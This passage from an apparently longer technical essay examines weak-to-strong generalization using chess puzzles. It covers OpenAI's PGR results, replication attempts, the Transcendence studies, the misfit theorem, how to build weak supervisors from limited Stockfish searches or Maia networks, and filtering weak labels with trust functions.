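One of the study's experiments avoided the problem by using images. AlexNet, an older image classifier, labelled photographs to train two students. Each student was a simple classifier that used the activations of a model pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, so their PGRs were 0.58 and 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore bring out an ability that nobody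 demonstrated during pretraining, at least in image recognition. As in chess, the student with the higher ceiling had the lower PGR, though here it was also more accurate.

The cleanest test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical families of models, one with chess games in its data and one without. An easier check would use only puzzles from games played after the pretraining data were collected. The models could not have memorized those games, though they could still benefit from having seen strong play.

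The other caveat is that future models may copy their supervisors' errors more easily. In the chess experiments, the students had seen many human games but had little chance to learn how a small language model goes wrong. Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, which fits this. If people rated around 1800 had supplied the labels, the students would already have been good at predicting moves like theirs, and could have fitted the labels by imitating players at that level. Such labels could produce a lower PGR than equally accurate labels from a small model. OpenAI's study did not include human supervisors.

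### Attempts to repeat the result

EleutherAI ran the most direct independent test of the wider study, but did not include chess. It had Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 language datasets that left room for a difference. The group's rule of thumb is that pretraining compute grows with the square of a model's parameter count, which would put the student's compute at about 250 times the teacher's. That gap is modest compared with the range of OpenAI's models, which spanned a factor of ten million.

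Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2024), in *Explanation, Debate, Align*, do report chess results, and they match OpenAI's. PGR is high for small gaps, falls for larger ones, and decreases as the student grows for a given supervisor. Several details suggest that the paper restates OpenAI's findings and does not provide new evidence for them:

- It claims to use GPT-4 family models over the same seven orders of magnitude, reached through OpenAI's public interface, and to have replaced each model's final layer. That interface does not let users replace a model's layers.
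- The replacement layer is a classifier of the kind OpenAI used for its two-answer language tasks. OpenAI's chess models had to write out a move.
- As the source of its puzzles, the paper cites a collection of Lichess games, not the puzzle file.
- It names two kinds of task in its set-up, language and chess, but also gives results for ChatGPT preference data, a dataset that OpenAI describes as proprietary.
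- For language, it repeats OpenAI's figure of a median PGR rising from about 25% to nearly 80%.

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report some numbers of their own, including significance tests and agreement rates, but their tables give one accuracy and one PGR for each training method, without separating chess from language. Their paper therefore has no chess measurement to compare with OpenAI's and should not count as a second confirmation.

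The Johns Hopkins study is a second test of small language models teaching larger ones to solve Lichess puzzles, but not a replication. Its models received a list of pieces instead of a game record. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also finetuned their students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. This may limit how much weak labels can disturb what a model has already learned. OpenAI tried LoRA for a similar reason and found no improvement.

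The differences matter most for OpenAI's two main findings. The largest Johns Hopkins student had about 23 times as many parameters as its teacher, so the study provides little evidence about gaps of many orders of magnitude. Every model also had a zero-shot score of zero, so no student could fall below its baseline. Testing either finding would require a family of models that covers a much wider range of sizes and can already solve some puzzles without training on them.

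## Which of a teacher's errors a student can correct

A student can play better than its teacher without already knowing chess. If the teacher's mistakes vary and its good moves are consistent, a student that learns the most common move will avoid many of the mistakes. But if the teacher keeps making the same mistake, the student will learn that too.

### Many players in one position

Suppose thousands of players reach the same position, where 40% choose the best move and 20% choose each of three mistakes. A network that learns to predict their moves will give the four moves roughly these probabilities. If it always plays the most probable one, it will always be right, although only 40% of the players were. If the other 60% had all made the same mistake, the players would have been just as accurate, but the network would always be wrong. The network can therefore correct the players' errors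 even when most of them miss the best move, as long as that move is more common than any single mistake.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the network favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability it predicts for a human player. Lower temperatures raise each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. The table shows how often the network finds the best move in the two cases.

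| Temperature | Three mistakes at 20% each | One mistake at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly by Harvard researchers, proves a general result that implies the network cannot beat the best of the players at a temperature of 1. The proof assumes that a randomly chosen player supplies the move for each position, that all players face the same range of positions, and that the network has unlimited data and fits it perfectly. The network's expected result at that temperature is then the average of the players' results. Under the same assumptions, at low enough temperatures, the network beats the best player if and only if always playing the most common move would.

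They also prove that two kinds of data meet this condition. One comes from a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays at random. In a position with 30 legal moves, a player who does this nine times out of ten will choose the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time, so the network would still always be right. The other comes from specialists, each perfect in one type of position and random elsewhere, as long as the test covers at least two types. Ten such specialists would produce the same 13% and 3%. Both proofs assume that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong moves, which is rarely true of people.

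### Outplaying everyone in the training data

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023. They trained separate networks of 50 million parameters from scratch, each using only games between players rated no higher than a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks learned to predict the next character in a text record of each game, which included the moves and the result but no rules, board positions or ratings.

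To rate the networks, the researchers first had three weakened levels of Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against versions of Maia, a model that imitates human players. These games gave the Stockfish levels ratings of 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each network then played 100 games against each level, losing any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

The networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 exceeded their caps only at low temperatures. At a temperature of 0.001, both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives a rating of about 1450 for the first, which would still mean an expected score of about 93% against a player rated 1000. The network with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. In *Transcendence*, a blog post about the study, Zhang and Malach (2024) trace the idea to a version of Maia that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but played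 at about 1500.

The researchers also examined 100 games that the network with the lowest cap played against the weakest Stockfish level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's average estimate of the network's chance of winning from 37.8% to 39.95%. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders.

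The experiment does not match the theory exactly, because these networks choose characters rather than whole moves. Suppose the best move in the example is the pawn move e4 and the three mistakes are all knight moves, which begin with N. The first character then has a 60% chance of being N, so a network that always picks the most probable character will play a knight move, even though e4 is the most common move.

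### Why the gain disappeared at 1500

Zhang and colleagues suggest that players rated 1000 resemble players rated 1500 who make extra random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 compared with those rated 2000. On this view, the mistakes that remain at 1500 come largely from gaps in the players' knowledge, so these mistakes no longer cancel out.

To support this, the researchers measured how evenly players' choices were spread in positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Choices were less evenly spread at higher rating caps. This is weak evidence, because such positions come mostly from openings and endgames, and moves can vary because several are equally good. The measure also doesn't show whether the best move is the most common one.

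All three networks ended up near 1500, so the limit could instead come from their size or training. Training the same network on stronger players' games would help distinguish these explanations. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a 200-game match in which a newer model scored 89% against the network with the 1500 cap. The newer model had also learned only by prediction, so this kind of training can produce much stronger play. But the two are different systems, so the match does not isolate the effect of the players' ratings.

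*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that weak players share mistakes. It collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at a chosen rating, gives a blunder as the most likely move at its lowest setting and the best move at higher ones. If these predictions are accurate, anyone who copies weak players' most common move in these positions will blunder.

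*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used invented facts instead of chess to control the errors. The researchers simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and believed false versions of the rest, then finetuned a small language model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

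Because real people often share misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues also tested experts who wrote more often about subjects they knew. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they kept closely enough to their own subjects. The chess equivalent would be a teacher that rarely labels positions it doesn't understand. A weak supervisor labels every puzzle, so the student doesn't get this benefit unless someone removes the doubtful labels.

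Zhang and colleagues stress that cancelling out errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could find. If no player in the data ever finds a certain kind of move, that kind of move will never be the most common.

### One label for each puzzle

In the puzzle experiments, each student learns from one supervisor that gives one move per position, so there is no crowd of players to average over. Burns and colleagues generated their chess labels at temperature 0, which removes much of the random error before the student trains on them. A supervisor that gave the best move a probability of 40% and three mistakes 20% each would supply the correct label. A label is wrong only when the supervisor gives some mistake a higher probability than the best move, and running it again would produce the same mistake.

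The remaining errors can cancel only across similar positions. The same is true of most positions in the *Transcendence* games, because after about 15 moves nearly every position in the data is unique. But the *Transcendence* networks learned from a huge number of games by many different people, whereas OpenAI's chess students learned from 50,000 labels from a single small model.

Whether a teacher's errors cancel out also depends on which moves the student treats as similar. If the teacher wrongly captures an undefended rook on a1 and an undefended knight on h5, a student that already recognizes undefended pieces can learn both mistakes as one habit, so they reinforce each other. Likewise, correct queen sacrifices on c1 in one puzzle and d8 in another reinforce each other only if the student can recognize that both draw a defender away from the back row. So earlier chess knowledge can help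 a student correct errors, but it can also make a teacher's bad habits easier to copy.

The supervisor's errors would be more likely to cancel out if the labels included its probabilities. Suppose that in five similar puzzles the supervisor gives the right idea a probability of 30%, but each time gives a different mistake 35% and divides the remaining 35% evenly among the other four mistakes. If the labels contain only the top move, all five are wrong. Averaged over the five puzzles, however, the right idea has a probability of 30% and each mistake only 14%, so a student trained on the probabilities could learn the right idea.

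### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues directly tested whether the kind of error matters, though only on language tasks with two possible answers. In one experiment, they represented science questions by the activations of a mid-sized model. The supervisor was a probe that used only some of the numbers in each activation, and the student was a probe that used all of them, so the student could learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly. The student did little better than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

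The researchers then took the correct answers and reversed enough of them at random to make the labels exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third version, they added random errors to the answers of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student came close to that supervisor's original accuracy, which means it had overcome the random errors but not the supervisor's own.

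They repeated the comparison on several datasets with six sets of labels, all equally accurate. One set came from a real weak supervisor. For the others, the researchers reversed the correct answers to:

- questions chosen at random
- the longest questions
- the shortest questions
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions that the ceiling model answered correctly with the most confidence

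Students' results varied greatly with the type of error. Errors on the longest questions follow a simple rule, and students quickly began to copy them. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but with the real supervisor's errors they often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes.

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the end of every question, so the student could copy it without working anything out. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from around 0.2 on the original tasks. PGR reached only 0.046 even with the added term rewarding confidence, which had raised it to around 0.8.

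These tests show that label accuracy alone does not determine how well a student will do. They don't show whether human supervisors' errors would be closer to random errors or to easily copied ones, and Burns and colleagues warn that random errors are a poor model of human ones. When the researchers added noise to the labels, students copied the supervisor more slowly, especially early in training, but ended up no better, because noise makes the supervisor's errors harder to learn but no less consistent.

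OpenAI ran none of these tests on chess, although they would be easy to build from the puzzle file. Researchers could keep a supervisor's correct labels and replace each wrong one with a random legal move. If students still did badly across large gaps between supervisor and student, easily copied mistakes would not explain the failure.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

If a student improves by not copying its teacher's errors, its disagreement with the teacher's labels may indicate how much it has improved. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove such a link for regression, where a model predicts a number. They measure error as the average squared difference from the correct values, and call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the weak labels the misfit. Their theorem is:

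student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose two chess positions are each worth one pawn to White, and the student treats them as identical. The supervisor values them at 0 and 4 pawns. The student fits these labels best by predicting 2 for both.

- Supervisor's error: (1² + 3²) / 2 = 5
- Misfit: (2² + 2²) / 2 = 4
- Student's error: (1² + 1²) / 2 = 1

The student has removed the difference between the two labels but kept the supervisor's average error, an overestimate of one pawn. If the supervisor had valued both positions at 2, the misfit would have been zero and the student would have been no more accurate than the supervisor.

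The theorem assumes that the student finds the closest possible fit to the supervisor's labels and that the correct function is among those the student could learn. It also assumes that these functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. The student's function is then the point in the set nearest to the supervisor's, and the correct function is another point in the set. These three points form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. A second version adds error terms to allow for limited data and for a student that can only come close to the correct function.

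In experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's gain over its supervisor was close to the misfit, which measures how much the two disagree. When Charikar and colleagues instead gave the supervisor the better representation of the data, the misfit matched how much worse the student was than its supervisor. Disagreement therefore indicates improvement only if the student is already better equipped for the task.

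Choosing a move differs from predicting a number because there is nothing halfway between two moves. Under the theorem's assumptions, a student that departs from a wrong value moves closer to the truth on average. A student that departs from a wrong move may choose another wrong move. In chess, the relation is:

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = share only the student gets right − share only the supervisor gets right

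The two models also disagree when they give different wrong answers, which doesn't affect the accuracy of either. So although OpenAI's larger chess students agreed less with their teachers, they did not necessarily play better. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the kind of disagreement can matter in classification, where a model chooses among fixed answers, but they expect the general link between disagreement and improvement to hold there too.

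*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error. But a student whose probabilities are closer to the truth may play no better. If training raises the best move's probability from 5% to 45% while a mistake stays at 50%, the student still plays the mistake at temperature 0.

The same paper lists rival explanations of weak-to-strong generalization. In one, the most useful examples contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. In chess, this might be a puzzle where the winning move is also an obvious capture. A weak supervisor could label it correctly just because of the capture, while a stronger student could learn from the same label why the move wins. The student might then solve puzzles where there is no obvious capture and the supervisor fails, even if none of the supervisor's errors cancel out.

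## Setting the supervisor's strength with search limits and human-imitation models

OpenAI varied the strength of its chess supervisors by changing their size, which probably changed the kind of mistakes they made as well as the number. To test the effect of error type on its own, researchers need supervisors that are equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. They could make one by limiting how far an engine searches, and another from a network that predicts human moves.

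### Restricting an engine's search

An engine's search depth is the number of half-moves (single turns by one player) it nominally looks ahead. The puzzle rated 695, with its queen sacrifice on c1, illustrates the effect of low depth. Suppose a very simple engine playing Black tries every sequence of moves up to its depth limit and then counts the material left on the board.

- At depth 1, it plays 22...Qxc1+ because the move wins a rook.
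- At depth 2, its search includes the reply 23.Bxc1, which costs Black the queen, so it moves the queen to safety instead.
- At depth 3, its search reaches 23...Re1 checkmate, and it plays 22...Qxc1+ again.

The depth-1 engine would give the correct label for a bad reason, while the depth-2 engine would search more thoroughly and give a wrong one. Real engines reduce the problem of correct labels given for bad reasons by playing out captures before they evaluate a position.

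Stockfish's search is also less uniform than this simple engine's. According to *Chess AI* (2021), it searches one half-move deeper at a time, following promising lines beyond the nominal depth and cutting others short or skipping them. At a low depth limit, it can therefore miss a combination short enough to fall within that limit. A deeper search finds these combinations because Stockfish stops using some of its shortcuts beyond a certain depth.

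At a fixed depth, an engine searches many more positions for some moves than for others. In matches reported in *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), Stockfish searched an average of 137 positions per move at depth 3, with a maximum of 1,625, and an average of 338 at depth 5, with a maximum of 10,611. A node limit instead fixes the number of positions searched. The engine then looks less far ahead when there are many plausible moves, so its mistakes depend on how complicated the position is as well as how long the combination is. Node limits also allow finer adjustment, since an experimenter can raise the limit from 500 nodes to 550 but can't set a depth between 2 and 3.

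Time limits are the hardest to reproduce, because a faster computer searches more positions in the same time. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) estimates that engines on ordinary computers search 10 to 100 million positions per second. At those speeds, an engine would search between 500,000 and 5 million positions in 50 milliseconds. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) could not reproduce an earlier study's 50-millisecond labels for this reason and used a depth limit instead. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) capped Stockfish at 100,000 nodes per move in some experiments, partly so that results would vary less between processors and between busy and idle machines.

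An engine's play can vary even with a fixed node limit. Engines store results from earlier searches, and reusing them has the same effect as searching more nodes. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), reused results made one copy of the engine Leela stronger than another with the same 1,500-node limit. To get the same labels twice, researchers should use the same engine version, run it on a single processor thread and clear its memory before each puzzle.

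### Stockfish's built-in strength settings

Stockfish has a Skill Level setting that runs from 0 to 20. Below 20, the engine compares several moves and sometimes deliberately plays one of the weaker ones. *Emergent World Models* found that a hundredfold cut in search time made little difference to how often Stockfish won at low levels, but a significant difference at higher levels. This would make sense if deliberate mistakes limit its strength at low levels much more than short searches do.

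The setting produces fairly even steps in strength. In a tournament in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, each step from level 0 to level 4 added between 91 and 141 Elo points. But it is a poor way to make a weak supervisor for this experiment, because the deliberate mistakes are partly random. A student might easily average them out, and we would then learn little about how it copes with a supervisor that has real blind spots.

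Users can also ask Stockfish to play at a particular Elo rating. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the range is 1320 to 3190, calibrated in games with two minutes per player plus one second per move and tied to CCRL, a rating list for chess engines. Stockfish converts the requested rating into a skill level, according to the note that accompanied the original code, reproduced in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). The rating setting therefore introduces the same deliberate mistakes.

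The same note describes the link to the CCRL list as "a bit weak". In Chesskobra's forum thread *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, another user reported that they had to set Stockfish 15.1 to about 2150 for it to play at around 2700 on the CCRL scale. This is one person's experience, but it is a reason to measure a supervisor's strength instead of relying on the setting. *CHSM8* states that the scale is an engine calibration and does not correspond to ratings from Lichess or FIDE, the international chess federation.

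### How many puzzles a restricted engine solves

*Out-of-distribution Tests* measured the first-move accuracy of Stockfish 17 on 1,000 puzzles under different limits.

| Depth limit | First-move accuracy | Time limit | First-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.2% | 0.05 seconds | 98.8% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5 seconds | 99.2% |
| 20 | 99.2% | 1 second | 99.2% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 1.5 seconds | 99.4% |

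All of these engines are far too accurate to serve as weak supervisors. Puzzles suit engines particularly well because many solutions are short sequences of checks and captures. On 100 ordinary positions, where several moves may be good, the depth-10 engine matched the study's reference moves only 52% of the time, and the depth-30 engine matched them 64% of the time.

Published ratings for restricted engines are similarly high. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* puts Stockfish 8 at about 3150 with a depth limit of 21, compared with 3300 without a limit. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* used a benchmark called *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* to estimate that its copy of Leela played at about 3050. Leela scored 59% against Stockfish 13 limited to 60,000 nodes per move, so the Elo formula puts Stockfish at just under 3000 with that limit. None of these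 sources measures puzzle accuracy at the very low limits a weak supervisor would need. Running Stockfish on 5,000 puzzles at depths 1 to 9, or with a few dozen to a few thousand nodes, would fill this gap and should take minutes on an ordinary computer.

Accuracy on puzzles is also a better basis than Elo for comparing supervisors, because two players with equal ratings can differ considerably at puzzles. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) compared two networks with tournament ratings of 2292 and 2299, which solved 88.6% and 95.4% of the puzzles respectively. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, has observed that strength in games depends mainly on the quality of a player's worst moves, according to *Playing Strength*, a page on a chess programming wiki. This may explain the difference, since a puzzle tests whether the player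 finds the best move.

Measuring Elo ratings precisely also takes many games. *CHSM8* reports a margin of error of about 50 points after 200 games and 30 after 1,000. According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare.

### Networks trained to predict human moves

Maia's networks instead learn to predict the move a person played, including blunders. The original Maia (2020) has separate networks for different rating bands, so Maia-1100 learned from players rated around 1100. Maia-2 (2024) combined the bands in one network, which receives the player's rating group as an input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with its predecessors on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, taking the original Maia's result from an earlier study.

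| | Maia | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | One per rating band | One | One |
| Rating control | Choice of network | 11 rating groups | Continuous scale |
| Positions the network reads | Current | Current | Current and seven previous |
| Human moves matched | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.1% |

Maia-3 represents a rating as a weighted average of two learned sets of numbers, one for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000. A rating of 1500 is 70% the first and 30% the second. An experimenter can therefore adjust the rating by a few points at a time, much as they can adjust an engine's node limit in small steps. Its developers also resampled the training games so that every skill level was equally represented, because most Lichess games are between mid-level players.

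The 57.1% figure measures how well Maia-3 predicts people's moves, and a better predictor of weak players will reproduce more of their mistakes. Accuracy could never reach 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. The improvement brings a supervisor's labels closer to those human players would supply.

Monroe and colleagues use the name Chessformer for Maia-3's architecture, which processes the board's 64 squares as separate units. The Harvard paper *Transcendence* uses the same name for its rating-capped networks, which have no connection with Maia-3.

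Maia-3 takes earlier positions as input, but Lichess's puzzle file provides only one, the position before the opponent's last move. The model can fill in the missing history by repeating the earliest position it has, but Monroe and colleagues found that its predictions were substantially better with seven real earlier positions. Maia-2 needs only the current position. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) chose it partly for this reason in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, noting that puzzles often come without the full game.

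Maia-3 also learned from Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025, so the puzzles it labels should come from later games. It may solve fewer puzzles than people with the same rating, because it learned from ordinary games, while people solving a puzzle know there is a strong move to find.

### Why a rating band is not a playing strength

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts Maia-1100 at about 1600 on human chess platforms, some 500 points above the players it imitates. This is probably because it plays the most likely move for players in its rating band, which leaves out many of their individual mistakes.

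An experimenter can bring the network closer to the strength of a typical player by sampling its moves at a temperature of 1, so that it plays each move with its predicted probability. The most probable moves contain only the mistakes that players at that level tend to share, which are the hardest for a student to correct. Sampling adds individual slips, which lower the accuracy of the labels but are easier for the student to average out. The most probable moves are therefore better labels for testing how students cope with human misconceptions, while sampled moves would better represent a single human supervisor. A description such as "a 1100-rated supervisor" is incomplete without the method of choosing moves and the resulting puzzle accuracy.

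### What each supervisor misses

A depth-limited engine fails when the point of a move lies beyond its search, even if the idea is familiar to people. In the classic smothered mate, a knight check drives the king into the corner, the attacker sacrifices the queen next to it, and the knight then mates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Many club players know the pattern, but the sequence from the knight check to the mate takes five half-moves, too many for a simple depth-3 search. The same search would never miss a piece it could safely capture on the next move, whereas people sometimes overlook one on the far side of the board.

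Search-limited engines and human-imitation models can also make similar mistakes. In the puzzle rated 695, the simple depth-2 engine moves its queen to safety, as a hurried beginner might. Maia does not search ahead, so some of its errors may come from this rather than from faithful imitation of people. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found evidence of this at the top level by giving a model both Maia-3's predictions and Stockfish's evaluations. For players rated above 2800, the evaluations improved predictions, most clearly where the move Maia-3 thought most likely had a tactical refutation and the player avoided it. Maia-3 was wrong in those positions because strong players calculate and it does not. Carlson did not use engine evaluations for players below 2500, so it is unclear how much the lack of search matters at the level of a weak supervisor.

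Researchers could sort puzzles by which supervisor is likely to fail. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* records the depth at which Stockfish first finds the move it chooses after its longest search. That depth indicates how hard a puzzle is for a shallow engine, while the puzzle's rating indicates how hard it is for people. The shallow engine should do better than Maia on puzzles with a low depth and a high rating, and Maia should do better on those with a high depth and a low rating.

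### Finding a student stronger than its teacher

The student needs the potential to play better than its supervisor, and general-purpose language models may not have it. Liu and colleagues tested 13 of them in more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, although most received a list of legal moves. Some lost to a program that moved at random, mainly because they failed to produce a legal move. Almost all played badly when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. The students in the OpenAI and Johns Hopkins puzzle experiments also had to answer this way.

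These models, which include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, and newer ones may play better. In October 2026, *CHSM8* still described general language models as weak players, but it relied on ChessArena rather than its own tests. Performance also depends on how researchers present the game. Ruoss and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, the record of the game to continue. It reached a Lichess rating of 1755, mostly against other programs, and solved 66.5% of the puzzles.

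Language models with specialized chess training have done much better. *CHSM8* cites a rating of 2697 for Queen, a 2026 system that connects a language model to a separate network for reading chess positions. A network that only plays chess would be simpler to use as a student, and Ruoss and colleagues have published several. They used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in positions from 10 million Lichess games, producing a dataset of 15.3 billion evaluations called ChessBench, and trained networks to predict the evaluations. To play, a network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate, without searching further ahead.

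The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, with credit given only when it played the whole solution correctly. The blitz rating comes from 174 games and includes some help from Stockfish, which could choose among the network's top five moves when all of them appeared almost certain to win. Against a pool of mostly programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical errors more severely, that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that ratings in the two pools may not be comparable. Even the lower rating is far above Maia-1100's estimated 1600. Monroe and colleagues have since trained a stronger network that also plays without search. It is rated 2466 on a scale where the ChessBench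 network is rated 2299.

Such a network has already learned from Stockfish, so its zero-shot baseline on puzzles would be close to the best score it could achieve, and weak labels could do little except make it worse. One solution would be to replace the final layer, which outputs a chance of winning, with an untrained layer that scores each legal move. The researchers would freeze the rest of the network and train the new layer to give the supervisor's move the highest score. The student would start out choosing moves more or less at random, but its activations would contain a great deal of chess knowledge. The experiment would test whether weak labels can bring that knowledge out.

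### A proposal for comparing error types

No published study seems to have trained a student on moves from a search-limited engine or a Maia network and then scored it against full-strength Stockfish. The nearest precedent is a side experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who varied how long Stockfish spent on each evaluation and trained small networks on the results. With limits of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, the networks solved 84.0%, 85.4%, 84.3% and 83.3% of 1,000 puzzles, differences small enough to be due to chance. But Stockfish solved 99.8% of the puzzles even with the shortest limit, so the experiment did not test a weak teacher.

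A direct test could work as follows.

1. Have Stockfish at many low node limits and Maia-3 at many rating settings attempt the same 5,000 puzzles. Choose one of each with the same first-move accuracy, say 40%.
2. Have both label another 50,000 puzzles and check that their accuracy still matches.
3. Train identical copies of the student on the two sets of labels, with the puzzles in the same order. Train another copy on the correct moves to find the ceiling. Repeat all three runs with different random seeds.
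4. Test every model on fresh puzzles, using full-strength Stockfish to evaluate moves that differ from the stored solutions.

Suppose the ceiling is 70%, the student trained on the engine's labels reaches 55%, and the student trained on Maia's labels reaches 46%, giving PGRs of 0.5 and 0.2. The supervisors are equally accurate and the student model and ceiling are the same, so the difference must come from the labels. With 5,000 test puzzles, the standard error of the difference between two students is at most about 1 point, so the choice of puzzles would be unlikely to explain a 9-point gap. The repeated runs would show whether chance in training could explain it.

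Supervisors matched on overall accuracy are still correct on different puzzles, and one set of correct moves might teach more than the other. A second version of the experiment could remove this difference by keeping only the puzzles that both supervisors get right or both get wrong. If both are right on 25 puzzles out of 100 and both wrong on 45, then 70 puzzles remain, and each supervisor's labels are 36% accurate. The labels can differ only in the wrong moves on those 45 puzzles. This version therefore isolates the effect of which wrong moves the supervisors choose, while the first also includes the effect of which puzzles they get wrong.

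The student's previous training could also affect the result. A language model trained on many human games may predict, and therefore copy, Maia's moves more easily than a shallow engine's. The ChessBench network was trained on positions from human games but not to predict the players' moves, so testing both kinds of student would help separate the effect of the supervisor's errors from the effect of familiarity. Using Stockfish both to supervise and to grade the student carries a smaller risk, because the student might learn Stockfish's general preferences and score higher on moves that miss the solution. Measuring first-move accuracy largely avoids this, and Leela could provide a second evaluation of the other moves.

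It is hard to predict which student would do better. Human errors may follow patterns that a network can easily learn, such as moving an attacked queen without looking for anything better. A shallow engine's errors depend on exactly what happens a few half-moves later, which a student that does not search may be unable to reproduce. Those errors could then act like random noise and cancel out, giving the engine's student the advantage. But if most of the engine's errors come from a simple habit, such as winning material when a mate lies just beyond its search depth, the student could copy them as easily as human ones.

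## Training only on the weak labels most likely to be right

If a supervisor's wrong labels can harm its student, an obvious remedy is to remove them from the training data. A filter has to find them without the answer key, using some other sign that a label is wrong, and it has to leave enough puzzles, of enough different kinds, for the student to learn from.

### The supervisor's own confidence

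The simplest sign that a label is right is the supervisor assigning it a high probability. Burns and colleagues tried training students on only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident. These probabilities were usually well calibrated, meaning that answers with a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Even so, the filter helped only when the labels were very bad, for example 60% correct, and stopped helping once they were about 70% to 80% correct.

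This is probably because the filter discards so many labels. Keeping 10% of OpenAI's 50,000 chess labels would leave 5,000 puzzles, mostly ones that are easy for the supervisor. Cleaner labels can make up for that loss only when many of the original labels are wrong.

OpenAI saw the same pattern in language tasks and chess but published no chess figures for it. Burns and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary and did not tune the method carefully. The thresholds also mean different things in the two settings. With two possible answers, 60% is barely better than guessing, but none of the Johns Hopkins chess models solved 60% of the test puzzles, even after training on correct solutions.

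### A network that scores the labels

The Johns Hopkins study replaces the supervisor's confidence with a trust function, a small network that estimates from the supervisor's internal activations whether a label is correct. The activations may contain signs of a mistake that the final probability does not show.

1. The researchers briefly finetune the teacher on 10,000 puzzles with correct solutions.
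2. The teacher answers a second set of puzzles with known solutions, and the researchers mark each move right or wrong.
3. They record the activations in the teacher's last layer at the final token of its move. A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smaller of the two teachers, this gives 1,024 numbers per puzzle.
4. They train a four-layer network to predict from these numbers whether the move was right. Its output is a score between 0 and 1.
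5. The teacher labels a separate pool of puzzles, and the trust function scores each label without access to the solution. The researchers keep the 50,000 labels with the highest scores.
6. The student goes through those 50,000 puzzles once.

Scoring adds little computation, because the teacher has to process every puzzle anyway to label it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues use AUC to measure how well the scores separate right labels from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.91 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.93 for the other teacher, OLMo2-1B. Purity, the share of kept labels that are correct, was 95% for Qwen3-0.6B and 93% for OLMo2-1B.

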